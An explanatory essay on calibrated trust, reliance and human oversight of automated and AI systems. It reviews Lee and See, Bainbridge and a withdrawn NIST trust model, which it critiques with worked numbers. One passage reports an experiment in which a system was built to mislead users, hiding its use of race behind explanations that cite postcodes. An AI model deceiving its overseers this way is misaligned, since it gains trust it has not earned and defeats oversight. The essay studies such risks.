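# Calibrated trust in human-AI collaboration, and oversight of tasks no person could do alone

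## Trust, reliance and oversight: the ideas needed

Calibrated trust is trust in a machine that matches how well the machine does its job. Research on it grew out of a worry of the 1980s, when studies found people following a computer's advice even when it was plainly wrong, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023). Other operators ignored warnings they should have acted on. Both worries now extend to chatbots, driver assistance and software that scans video.

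For example, a security guard at a harbour might be responsible for 200 cameras. Nobody can watch 200 pictures at once, so the harbour uses software that scans them all and shows the guard a clip, called an alert, when it detects something. A false alarm is an alert raised when there is no real event, and a miss is a real event that raises no alert.

The guard can't do the job without believing that when the screen shows no alerts, nothing in the harbour needs attention. This belief is hard to check. The guard can open every alert and see whether it was worth raising, but when the software misses something, there is no alert to open. A guard who keeps four live feeds on a side monitor sees 2% of what the cameras record and relies on the software for the other 98%.

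Lawyers who draft with AI have a similar problem. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) observes that a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but a precedent the tool missed leaves no trace in the document. The lawyer discovers it only by doing the research again.

### Trust and reliance

The most useful definition of trust here comes from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of work on people and automated systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A guard would not need to trust the software if they could see all the footage, which would remove the uncertainty, or if a miss had no consequences for them, which would remove the vulnerability. Reliance is the behavior of acting on the software's output or leaving a task to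 it.

Other authors define trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the act of depending on someone. Lee and See distinguish these using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Workload, lack of time, the operator's confidence in their own skill and other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance. A researcher who defines trust as the act of relying cannot separate these influences from trust, or ask whether people rely on things they do not trust.

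Trustworthiness is how well a system actually performs and behaves in a given use, whatever anyone believes about it. Perceived trustworthiness is the user's own judgement of that quality. Suppose two guards use the same harbour software on alternate nights. One saw it catch an intruder last week, and the other has spent a month opening alerts about gulls, so their opinions of it differ widely. A questionnaire would measure those opinions, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives this as the weakness of measuring perceived trust, because users may misjudge what the system can do.

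Research on trust between people usually bases such a judgement on the other person's ability, integrity and benevolence. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) remarks that ability carries over to software reasonably well, but that the other two are hard to apply to something that is not an agent. Lee and See offer a workable translation of the three into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The guard can learn about performance from past alerts, about process from some account of how the software picks out movement, and about purpose by asking whether the maker designed it for open water or for shop aisles. The last question is easy to skip, but a good record in shops may be very weak evidence of how the software will perform on a quay.

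Trust and reliance often go together, but a person can have either without the other. A warehouse worker whose employer requires her to follow routing software relies on it all shift, even if she thinks it is bad. A fluent French speaker may trust a translation program with a French menu but never use the program because she doesn't need it.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information helped bring users' confidence into line with the system's reliability, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

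Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared human and AI explanations of problems in electrical engineering. The students thought highly of their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help for fear of looking foolish. They used the AI a great deal even though they doubted it. One called it "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning.

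Eight interviews cannot establish how common this pattern is, and the students reported their own habits. The sample is also too small to support Pal and colleagues' suggestion that trust and reliance may operate independently in education, particularly as Lee and See found across many earlier studies that people tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they do not. Lee and See's view that trust guides reliance without completely determining it fits both those studies and the students' accounts.

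The distinction matters when reading experiments in this field because, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. By that measure, the warehouse worker would count as trusting her routing software completely, whether or not she does.

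Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose a design that separates trust, reliance and the robot's capability. Players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and may hand any share of the work to a robot, which sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time, depending on the round. The share handed over measures reliance. Every 20 pieces, the belt stops and players report how far they trust the robot. The experimenters set the robot's capability, so they can compare all three. The paper describes a plan for about 100 participants and reports no results, but the design illustrates well what a proper measurement needs.

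### Calibrated trust

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well a person's trust fits a system. One of them, calibration, is the correspondence between the person's trust and the system's capability. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust.

Resolution is how finely trust registers differences in capability. It is poor when capability varies a great deal and trust barely moves.

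Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions or times. A guard whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the harbour software to pick out vans but doubt that it can pick out swimmers. With high temporal specificity, the guard's trust would drop when fog came in and recover when the fog lifted.

Some invented numbers show why calibration alone is not enough. The harbour gate has a number-plate reader that is right 95% of the time by day and 60% by night. The guard expects it to be right 85% of the time at any hour. In 24 hours it reads 700 plates, 500 by day and 200 by night.

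| | Plates read | Wrong readings | Wrong readings the guard expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 500 | 25 | 75 |
| Night | 200 | 80 | 30 |
| Total | 700 | 105 | 105 |

The guard rates the reader at 85%, which is exactly correct over the whole 24 hours, so the guard's trust is perfectly calibrated overall. Yet the guard underrates the reader by ten percentage points during the day and overrates it by 25 at night. The reader's capability changes by 35 points between day and night while the guard's trust stays the same, so that trust has the poorest possible resolution and no temporal specificity. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes the broader point that calibration relates trust to actual capability under the conditions users meet, which a single overall trust score does not capture.

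The error affects what the guard does. Suppose the guard retypes any plate that the reader seems less than 80% likely to have read correctly, and never makes a mistake when retyping. A guard who assumes 85% accuracy for every plate retypes none, and all 105 wrong readings go through. A colleague who knows the separate figures for day and night retypes the 200 night readings and lets only 25 errors through. A more cautious site might use a threshold of 90%. The first guard would then retype all 700 plates, including the 500 daytime ones that the colleague would leave alone.

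Better calibration of this kind will not remove the colleague's 25 remaining errors, because the colleague knows that the reader fails on one daytime plate in twenty but not which one. Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard, which requires a person to accept each output that is right and reject each one that is wrong. Williams proposes to measure it with two rates, the share of correct output that a person accepts and the share of incorrect output that a person catches. The colleague catches 80 of the 105 wrong readings, or 76%, but accepts only 475 of the 595 correct ones, about 80%, because retyping everything at night throws out 120 correct readings. The guard with the flat 85% and the lower bar accepts all 595 correct readings and catches none of the wrong ones. To catch more than 76% without retyping everything, the colleague would need some clue about the individual plate, such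 as mud or glare.

Mehrotra and colleagues found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust, and some authors infer calibrated trust from behaviour. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, describe calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to what a system can do, and say that the absence of both misuse and disuse reflects it. But that absence can be a misleading sign of calibration. If the warehouse worker's routing software is excellent, her employer's orders will prevent both misuse and disuse, though she will still trust it far too little.

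### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to fail to monitor the machine or to make biased decisions. Disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped. Researchers now mostly use "over-reliance" for accepting wrong output and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct output.

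Trusting automation too much or too little can have serious consequences. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse largely to false alarms, which they blame on designers who forget how rare the event to be detected is. Suppose the harbour software wrongly flags only one harmless clip in a thousand. Among 100,000 clips containing ten real events, it will raise about 100 false alarms and at most ten true ones. A guard who finds nothing in ten out of eleven alerts will soon open them slowly, or not at all. The designer can make the software less sensitive, but then it will miss more real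 events, and the guard has no easy way to notice the change.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over correct information that contradicts it. It leads people to act on wrong suggestions (errors of commission) and to overlook problems the machine did not point out (errors of omission). A guard makes an error of commission by sending a patrol to a pier because of an alert when the next monitor shows that the pier is empty. A guard makes an error of omission by failing to react to a man climbing the fence on that monitor because no alert came. If the climber appears only on one of the 196 feeds nobody has open, missing him is not automation bias, because the guard had no information that contradicted the lack of an alert.

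The remaining category, abuse, is the fault of designers and managers who automate whatever they can without regard for how it affects human performance. The operator's job becomes whatever is left over.

### The overseer as a fallback

Oversight here means a person's ability to notice that a system is going wrong and to change the outcome in time. For most of the history of automation, the overseer could do the machine's task and had usually done it before it was automated. They watched the machine work and took over when it failed. Lisanne Bainbridge described the weaknesses of this arrangement in 1983.

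The autopilot is the standard case. A pilot can fly the aircraft by hand, has instruments that show what the autopilot is doing, and can disconnect it. The terms "misuse" and "disuse" also assume an operator who could do the task without the automation. Parasuraman and Riley define use as the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, and only someone who can carry on without it has a real option to switch it off. The paper-mill operators could reject the controllers because they knew how to run the mill. The officers of the Royal Majesty knew how to navigate and had a whole day to do it.

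An overseer who knows the job can also compare the system's choices with their own. If an autopilot turns left where the pilot would not have, the pilot has a reason to check. Training helps too. Goroza and colleagues point out that pilots and industrial operators learn the limits of their systems, while members of the public often do not know them.

The harbour guard has only part of this. The guard would recognise a break-in at once if shown the right clip, but cannot take over watching 200 cameras when the software fails, and switching it off would leave nearly all of them unwatched. Lee and See note that in organisations, trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical", so a manager who cannot watch every employee has to trust some of them.

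### Two claims about trust and AI

In March 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft report, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, which it later withdrew. In it, Stanton and Jensen (2021) claim that trust "based on user perceptions" will be necessary for any human-AI collaboration. They also claim that people now ask automation to do "tasks that we can't" rather than human tasks. In a news release about the draft, NIST (2021) quoted Stanton as calling this "work that humans can't do alone" and giving the example of a system that monitors a very large number of video feeds and spots a child falling into a harbour.

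Evidence on the claim about trust must distinguish trust from reliance. Useful sources are cases of people working with systems they distrust, surveys that ask the same people what they trust and what they use, and experiments that vary a system's accuracy and separately record attitudes, behaviour and results.

The obvious way to test the claim about tasks beyond human ability is to have people try the tasks without the machine, including after hours on watch. To find out whether anyone can still oversee the machine, researchers need records from working camera systems and from people supervising AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. They also need seeded tests, in which someone stages events in front of a camera and counts how often the system or the guard catches them.

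## The NIST model of user trust, and whether trust is necessary

When Stanton and Jensen wrote their draft, NIST was already working on ways to measure the accuracy, security and other technical qualities of AI systems. They argue that good scores on those measures won't ensure that people adopt AI, because the user decides whether to trust it. They propose a model of how users decide, and hope that research on it will help large parts of the population use and accept AI.

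The draft's abstract refers to "improved security monitoring", but the draft doesn't mention video feeds. The example of a child falling into a harbour comes from NIST's news release of 19 May 2021, eleven weeks after the draft.

### The argument for trust

The argument starts from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that trust reduces complexity. Nobody can plan for everything another person might do, so when we trust someone, we ignore most of the possibilities and act as if there were only a few. Luhmann thought technology would make the future more complex and that people would need more trust to cope with it. He did not expect science and technology to bring events under control and so make trust unnecessary.

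Muir, one of the first researchers to study trust in automation, applied a similar idea to machines in 1994. An operator can't know everything an automated system might do, so both its technical properties and the operator's impression of it matter. Muir gave the example of cash machines, which some people used and others avoided, even though the machines were the same. Muir concluded that the difference must come from something people bring to the situation. Later experiments found that operators could report how much they trusted a system, that its properties affected their trust in sensible ways, and that trust correlated with use.

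Stanton and Jensen think AI makes users even less sure of how a system will behave. A system that learns may give two different answers to the same request, and even its builders can't always predict how it will change. The user therefore has to decide whether to trust it without knowing what it will do. The system's actual trustworthiness affects that decision only as far as the user perceives it. They conclude that trust based on perceptions "will be necessary of any human-AI collaboration".

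The correlation between trust and use supports only the weaker conclusion that trust helps to predict who will use a machine. Some people may use a machine they distrust, and others may avoid a cash machine for reasons other than distrust, such as living next door to the bank or enjoying talking to the cashier.

Luhmann's point doesn't show that trust is necessary either, because he thought distrust could also reduce complexity. A person who has reasons to think a stranger is lying can rule out many possibilities too. The draft reports this view and a proposal by Lewicki, McAllister and Bies that many of the healthiest relationships in organisations combine high trust with high distrust. It also cites Gambetta's remark that contracts and rules let people rely less on trust, although Gambetta did not think they could replace it.

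### The equations

The model calculates T(u, s, a), the trust that a user u has in a system s in a context a:

T = UTP × PST

User trust potential (UTP) is a person's general readiness to trust AI. It depends on attributes such as personality, culture, age, gender, technical competence and experience with other AI systems. Perceived system trustworthiness (PST) is how trustworthy a particular system seems to that person for a particular task. Both range from 0 to 1. A user with a UTP of 0 distrusts every AI system, and if UTP is 1, the user's trust depends only on PST.

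PST has two parts of its own:

PST = UX × PTT

UX, or user experience, is mainly usability: how efficiently and effectively people can use the system and how satisfied they are with it. PTT, or perceived technical trustworthiness, is the user's judgement of nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. The model adds up their contributions:

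PTT = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p₉s₉

Here p is pertinence, which is how much a characteristic matters to the user in this context, and s is sufficiency, which is how good the system's score on it seems, given the risk. To find p, the user rates the importance of each characteristic from 1 to 10. Calling that rating q, the model divides it by the sum of all nine ratings, so that the weights add up to 1:

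p = q ÷ (q₁ + q₂ + … + q₉)

Sufficiency is the measured value of the characteristic, m, such as 90% accuracy, divided by the risk the user sees in the context, r, on a scale from 1 to 10:

s = m ÷ r

Stanton and Jensen call this illustrative. They assume that the parts are independent and multiply together, and they leave it to later research to determine how the parts really combine, how to rate risk, and what scale sufficiency should use. In the news release, Stanton asked the scientific community to suggest experiments that could validate the ideas. The equations are therefore a proposal about which things affect trust and in which direction. Working through the draft's examples is still useful because some results are odd enough to rule out this form of the model.

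### The doctor and the music listener

In one of the draft's two examples, a 56-year-old doctor uses an AI system for diagnosis in a critical care unit, where the risk is 10. In the other, a 26-year-old student uses a system that picks music, where the risk is 2. Stanton and Jensen calculate the contribution of accuracy in each case but never add up the contributions of all nine characteristics. The table gives those totals, calculated from their ratings and values.

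| | Doctor's rating (q) | Diagnosis system's value (m) | Contribution (p × s) | Student's rating (q) | Music system's value (m) | Contribution (p × s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 0.012 | 9 | 90% | 0.092 |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 0.013 | 9 | 95% | 0.097 |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 0.012 | 9 | 85% | 0.087 |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 0.005 | 3 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 0.005 | 3 | 30% | 0.010 |
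| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 0.012 | 2 | 2% | 0.000 |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 0.013 | 2 | 5% | 0.001 |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 0.000 | 2 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 0.002 | 5 | 0% | 0.000 |
| PTT, from unrounded figures | | | 0.074 | | | 0.288 |

Some of the doctor's weights in the draft are wrong. The draft gives accuracy a weight of 0.12, but her ratings add up to 65, so the weight should be 9/65, or 0.138. It also gives objectivity and security 0.07 each instead of 0.046. The errors largely cancel out, and the printed weights would give a total of 0.073.

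To calculate each person's trust, these totals must be multiplied by that person's UTP and UX, but the draft describes the doctor and the student without giving those values. If the doctor had a UTP of 0.8 and a UX of 0.9, her trust would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.074, or about 0.053. Even with the highest possible UTP and UX, her trust could not exceed 0.074.

The student's total is almost four times the doctor's, although the doctor has the better system. Without the division by risk, the diagnosis system would score 0.74 and the music system 0.58, each using its own user's weights. Dividing the doctor's score by 10 and the student's by 2 reverses the order. It makes sense for the doctor's total to be lower, since a wrong diagnosis could kill a patient, while a bad song wastes a few seconds of the student's time.

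However, the division lowers scores too much. If a diagnosis system in critical care scored 100% on all nine characteristics, its PTT would be only 0.1, because every value is divided by 10. That is about a third of the score of a music app with no privacy and almost no safety. Stanton and Jensen warn against reading trust in the model as a literal probability, but this comparison is implausible on any reading of the scale.

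The draft describes a well-known 1995 model of trust in organisations that could form the basis of a better approach. In this model, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman separate trust from perceived risk. People take the risk of relying on someone if their trust exceeds the risk they see. Under that rule, high risk requires high trust, but people could still trust a flawless system enough to rely on it.

Adding up the nine contributions creates another problem, because eight characteristics can make up for a complete failure on the ninth. The doctor gives accountability the top rating of 10, and the system scores zero for it, but raising that score to 100% would lift the total only from 0.074 to 0.089. A doctor might reasonably refuse to use a system for which nobody is accountable, however accurate it is.

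### Trust and actual performance

Suppose the harbour guard knows the camera software only from the maker's brochure, which claims that it detects 95% of intruders. With 95% as the measured value, the equations give the same trust whether the software actually detects 95% of intruders or 60%. To check whether the guard's trust is calibrated, someone would have to compare T with a separate figure for actual performance, and the model has no term for one. Measured values enter the model only as part of the user's judgement, so it describes how much someone trusts a system but not whether they should.

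Anyone using the model to improve a product would find that raising the doctor's UX from 0.5 to 1 doubles her trust, while raising the system's accuracy from 90% to 100% increases it by about 2%. UX includes how many errors people make with the system, so a higher UX might reflect a real improvement, but a more enjoyable screen would also raise it.

Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, made a similar complaint about the draft in *Standard Evasions*, an essay in Real Life. Keyes objects that NIST set out to measure trust without asking whether the systems deserve it, and that the model treats mistrust as a fault in users' perceptions. In the draft's defence, Stanton and Jensen meant it to accompany NIST's work on technical trustworthiness, and a model of what people believe has to allow for false beliefs. But connecting the two lines of work would require comparing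 users' trust with the systems' performance, which the draft doesn't propose.

### What trust might be necessary for

Trust could be necessary for people to adopt AI by choice, for people and AI to perform well together, or for anyone to use AI at all. The evidence differs for each.

The case that trust is necessary is strongest for voluntary adoption, the main subject of the NIST draft. People with a choice are more likely to use a system they trust, but even then trust isn't strictly necessary. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed chose to use an AI whose mathematics they doubted, because no one was available to help at night.

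The harbour guard might do the same. If the guard thinks the software catches only one intruder in five, it is still worth running on the 196 feeds nobody has open, because one in five is better than none and the guard can check each alert. But the guard has to take a screen with no alerts on trust.

Good performance requires trust that fits the system, and more trust may make performance worse. The draft describes some of the evidence for this, an experiment with a number puzzle. Participants see the sequence 2, 4, 6, guess the rule and propose other sequences to test their guess. Most people guess "add two" and propose only sequences that follow it, such as 8, 10, 12. They often fail to discover that the real rule allows any increasing series.

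People who were less trusting by disposition, or whom the experimenters had put in a distrustful frame of mind, were more likely to propose sequences that broke their own rule, which helped them do better on the puzzle. The experiment studied distrust in general, not distrust of AI, so it can't establish how distrust affects work with a machine. But it gives some reason to doubt that a more trusting user is a better partner. A guard who is sure of the software has little reason to test it, but a suspicious guard might walk past a camera after dark to see whether an alert comes up.

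Too little trust also harms performance if it leads people to reject correct output. For example, a guard might spend the night retyping number plates that the automatic reader got right.

Trust is not necessary for every use of a system. Keyes points to software that tracks people at work and lets employers fire them for not keeping pace. Workers may have no choice but to use it, and Keyes describes such people as trapped rather than trusting. The warehouse worker with the routing software is in the same position.

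Stanton and Jensen could reply that obeying a machine under orders isn't collaboration. That would keep their sentence true only by making willingness part of the meaning of "collaboration", and we would then learn little from it about workplaces where managers choose the software. More seriously, their abstract claims that reliance on voice assistants "implies that they are deemed trustworthy to some degree". This treats reliance as proof of trust, a confusion that Lee and See's definitions avoid, and means that no evidence could count against the claim.

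### Criticism of trust as a goal

Everett and colleagues note in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) that many people who build AI want users to trust it so that they will adopt it. NIST still links trust with adoption. In slides from April 2026, it says its Information Technology Laboratory aims to strengthen trust in AI, accelerate adoption and expand American dominance through measurement, testing and standards (NIST, 2026). Critics of the 2021 draft gave several reasons to be careful with this aim.

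One is that a system can work well for someone other than its user. In *AI User Trust Comments* (2021), a response to the draft, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked NIST to add loyalty to the nine characteristics. It defines a loyal AI system as one that successfully serves or adopts someone's goals and interests. In the medical example, a system loyal to the hospital might keep down the cost of care, and one loyal to the doctor might reduce her legal liability, but neither would necessarily be best for the patient.

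The model could easily accommodate this as a tenth term in the sum, and the institute itself suggested that loyalty might form part of accountability. The comment also points to a gap between the draft's theory and its equations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, which Stanton and Jensen describe at length, includes benevolence, the sense that the other party wishes you well, but none of Stanton and Jensen's nine characteristics clearly corresponds to benevolence.

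Keyes and two colleagues found the same gap in interviews with trans people about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. The interviewees expected the assistants to work but worried about what Apple and Amazon were using them for, including collecting personal information. A high score for accuracy or reliability would not address that worry, and a system that collects data more reliably might make it worse.

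The Future of Life Institute also pointed out that the doctor is acting for someone else. A patient may distrust the doctor, the software or both, but the equation includes only one user. One could calculate the patient's trust separately, or count the danger to the patient as part of the doctor's risk. Neither method would represent how trust in the doctor affects the patient's trust in the software.

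Another reason for caution is that people can be led to trust a bad system. VentureBeat, a technology news site, contrasted the draft with a 2019 experiment in which Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani created an AI system designed to mislead people. A system might use race to make decisions while its explanation mentions only postcodes. Because postcodes correlate with race, the explanation can closely match the system's decisions and still hide the use of race. The researchers found that such explanations could persuade people to trust a system that used prohibited attributes.

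VentureBeat also described an experiment at IBM Research in which people predicted a person's income with help from an AI. Seeing how confident the AI was in each prediction raised people's trust but did not improve their decisions. This may be because people need knowledge the AI lacks in order to correct its errors, and a confidence score can't provide that knowledge.

Both experiments are consistent with the draft's description of trust. Stanton and Jensen hold that trust depends on perception, and an explanation that fools people is a clear example of perception differing from fact. The results are a problem for anyone who treats higher trust as a success, because in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment the increase in trust was itself the harm.

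*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, by Benk and Sokol, raises a broader objection that also applies to calibrated trust. In its example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, and it is right about the length. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool was well founded, but the tool compared only the paths' lengths, when shelter or turning back might have mattered more.

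Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, where people can list the options and possible outcomes, from large-world problems, where they can't. Calibration suits small-world problems because it requires that someone can establish which outputs were correct, that the standard stays the same, and that people agree on what the decision is about. In a large-world problem, people may not know what they want until they have thought about the choice, and the AI may change what they want.

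They also treat trusting advice as only one way to handle uncertainty. People can instead follow a rule, keep to a routine or proceed in small steps. This weakens the argument that complexity, as Luhmann describes it, makes trust necessary. For example, a harbour could send a patrol along the quay every hour regardless of what the software shows, so it would rely less on the software to detect everyone.

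The best reply is that many tasks people give to machines have a small-world problem at their centre. For example, a child has either fallen off a pier or not, and someone can test the detection software by dropping a dummy into the water. Calibrated trust is a sensible aim for such tasks, but it is a less complete guide when the software flags "suspicious" people, because guards, managers and the public may disagree about who counts as suspicious.

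Benk and Sokol accept much of this. They say trust remains relevant, and they object only to calibration as an aim for every kind of decision. They also consider a proposal by Guo and colleagues to define good reliance mathematically, by comparing a user with an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of each outcome and updates beliefs rationally. They reply that this works only once someone has settled what the problem is. That seems right, but their paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't establish that people would decide better with the kind of AI help they favour. A person who asks an AI to help frame a problem must also judge whether it is good at framing problems, and calibration matters for that judgement too.

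### The withdrawal and NIST's later work

NIST invited comments on the draft until 30 July 2021 and said on its project page that the authors would review them all before publishing a final version. Instead, NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023. The notice on the cover gives no reason and names no replacement, though it includes standard wording that another publication may have replaced the draft. The withdrawal shouldn't be read as a finding that the model was wrong, particularly as the project page now describes the project as foundational for NIST's later research on measuring trust.

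That research has concentrated on questionnaires. NIST's programme page is called *Human-Centered SI*, following a September 2026 executive order that replaced "AI" with "super intelligence". It describes a study that tested whether existing questionnaires about trust in automation also work for AI. NIST surveyed federal employees and members of the public, and in both groups scores were mostly related to the causes and effects of trust as theory predicts.

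For its public survey, *Questionnaire Exploring Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, NIST planned to recruit 1,200 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each would complete one of two questionnaires after reading descriptions of AI systems. A third would read that the systems were 75% accurate, a third that they were 99% accurate, and a third nothing about accuracy.

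This design can show whether stated accuracy affects trust, which the 2021 model assumes. But participants only imagined using the systems, so they never saw one make a mistake or had to decide whether to accept its answer. The study supports using the questionnaires to measure an attitude, but it can't show whether that attitude fits a working system or leads people to rely on it. The programme page mentions no test of the 2021 equations.

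NIST later used the findings in a programme that had people try real chatbots. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe its pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Testers used them to learn about a television series without spoilers, plan a meal or plan a trip. In the questionnaire in the pilot report, NIST (2025), testers answer whether they agree that "I trust the application" and "I can rely on the application", and how likely they are to act on the advice and use the application again. These questions separate trust from what a person intends to do, which the draft's abstract did not. The report's example results include scores for other questions but not for the two about trust and reliance.

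The pilot also collected the kind of evidence needed to study calibration. Annotators judged the applications' answers, and testers gave their impressions. NIST converted both into risk scores out of 10, where a higher score means more risk. In field tests of one travel planner, the annotators' score was 3.06 and the testers' was 1.67. For a television application, the annotators' score was 3.58 and the testers' was 5.00.

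The testers saw less risk than the annotators in the travel planner and more in the television application. They may therefore have had too much confidence in the planner and too little in the television application, but the comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions. The overall field-test scores, 2.36 and 4.29, average the two groups' scores and so hide the difference between what users believed and what the annotators found.

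## What an overseer can check when the machine sees more than a person can

The annotators in NIST's pilot could read a travel planner's whole answer before judging it, but the harbour guard can't do the same with the camera software, which raises no alert for nearly everything it scans. This is the kind of work Stanton and Jensen describe in their second claim, that we now ask automation "to do tasks that we can't". How much an overseer can check depends greatly on how the task exceeds a person's abilities.

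### Volume, speed and hidden patterns

Stanton and Jensen base the claim on patterns in large amounts of data, which they call "impossible for the human brain to comprehend". In the later news release, NIST quoted Stanton as saying "difficult" instead. But even "difficult" doesn't describe a child falling into a harbour, which almost anyone would recognise from the right ten seconds of video.

In Stanton's example, each clip is easy to judge, but there are too many for one person to watch. Two hundred cameras record 4,800 hours of footage a day, and a guard watching one feed at a time would need 600 eight-hour shifts to get through it. With enough money, a harbour could hire enough people, so Stanton's later phrase, "work that humans can't do alone", fits this case better than the draft's "tasks that we can't".

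Speed is a separate problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions pressurised water nuclear reactors, where some failures happen within a few seconds. An engineer given the readings and an afternoon might work out the right response, but it is needed immediately.

Some patterns are invisible to people however long they look. For example, software could use heart recordings that look normal to every cardiologist to predict which patients will have a stroke within five years. A cardiologist could study one of the recordings for a week and still be unable to tell whether the prediction was right.

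A guard can check any single clip, and an engineer can replay a fast decision afterwards, but the cardiologist has to wait and see what happens to the patient. Many systems combine these difficulties. The harbour has more footage than its guards can watch, and reviewing the recording the next morning would be too late to save a child in cold water.

### Machines did such things before AI

People have long used machines for tasks beyond their own abilities, so the draft's statement that "no longer are we asking automation to do our tasks" wrongly implies that this is new. Radar found ships in fog that no lookout could see. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that a computer could make fully specified decisions faster than a person, considering more dimensions and using more accurate criteria.

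Part of the claim still holds, because Bainbridge was describing decisions that people could specify completely. An engineer who couldn't keep up with such a computer could still read its rules and work out by hand what the output should have been in a few cases. Stanton and Jensen are describing systems that learn from data. Nobody has written down the rule by which the harbour software distinguishes a falling child from a falling sack. People have to test it on examples, and the results may not apply to cases unlike those examples or to the next version of the software.

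Learning systems have also taken over more of the recognition. A radar operator decided which echoes were ships, whereas a guard judges only the clips that the camera software selects. Alarm systems did some of this in 1983, but an alarm that sounds when a tank passes a set temperature is easy to test with a thermometer.

A narrower, more defensible claim is that people now give machines more tasks whose results can't be checked against a written rule. The lack of a rule matters most when the overseer also can't do the task.

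### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge considers an operator whose only job is to check that a plant's automatic controls are working. She cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An automatic alarm must therefore detect unlikely faults. But someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator whose equipment has run well for a long time won't monitor it closely. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, she adds, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

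Even a perfectly attentive operator would have what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The plant installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, who now has to check that it is doing the job well. To check its decisions in real time, the operator would have to make the same decisions at least as quickly and as well. Since they can't, Bainbridge says they can only judge at some "meta-level" whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable. And if the plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, an operator who disagrees with it has no clear reason to prefer their own view.

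The argument is strongest when the machine has better judgement than the person. *Ironies of Automation* describes a computer that does the job better, but *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates this as "more reliably, or cheaper". The difference is important because a person may still be a good judge of the work if the machine is merely cheaper. The harbour guard is probably a better judge of any one clip than the software, but doesn't know which of the unflagged clips to open.

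Checking can also be much easier than doing the task. A lawyer might need an hour to find a useful precedent but only a minute to confirm that a cited one exists. Bainbridge's conclusion applies to real-time checks and doesn't rule out slower checks on recorded decisions.

Bainbridge recommends that if the operator must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and criteria the operator can understand and work at a pace the operator can match, even if this is less efficient. She also recommends that automatic systems fail obviously, because she warns that a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. A harbour camera that goes black fails obviously, but one whose lens collects salt all winter may just send fewer alerts.

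For failures that develop within seconds, she recommends a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She says engineers should not build the plant if they can't provide one and a failure would have unacceptable consequences. This seems right, because an overseer who can't act in time offers no protection.

The harbour divides the work according to the Fitts list, an approach that gives people and machines the tasks each does best, so the software scans and the guard judges. Bainbridge reports the criticism that this approach ignores how the two work together and how to keep the person effective. At the harbour, for example, the guard's judgement can't help with any clip that the software doesn't pass on.

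### When checking pays

A person can calculate whether to check a machine's output from the probability p that the output is right, the loss L from an uncaught error, the cost c of a check, and the probability d that a check finds an error if there is one.

Someone who doesn't check expects to lose (1 − p) × L on each output. Someone who checks pays c and still suffers the loss if the check fails to find an error, so they expect to lose c + (1 − p) × L × (1 − d). Checking is therefore worthwhile if

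(1 − p) × L × d > c

This assumes that finding an error prevents the whole loss, and that the person never rejects correct output by mistake.

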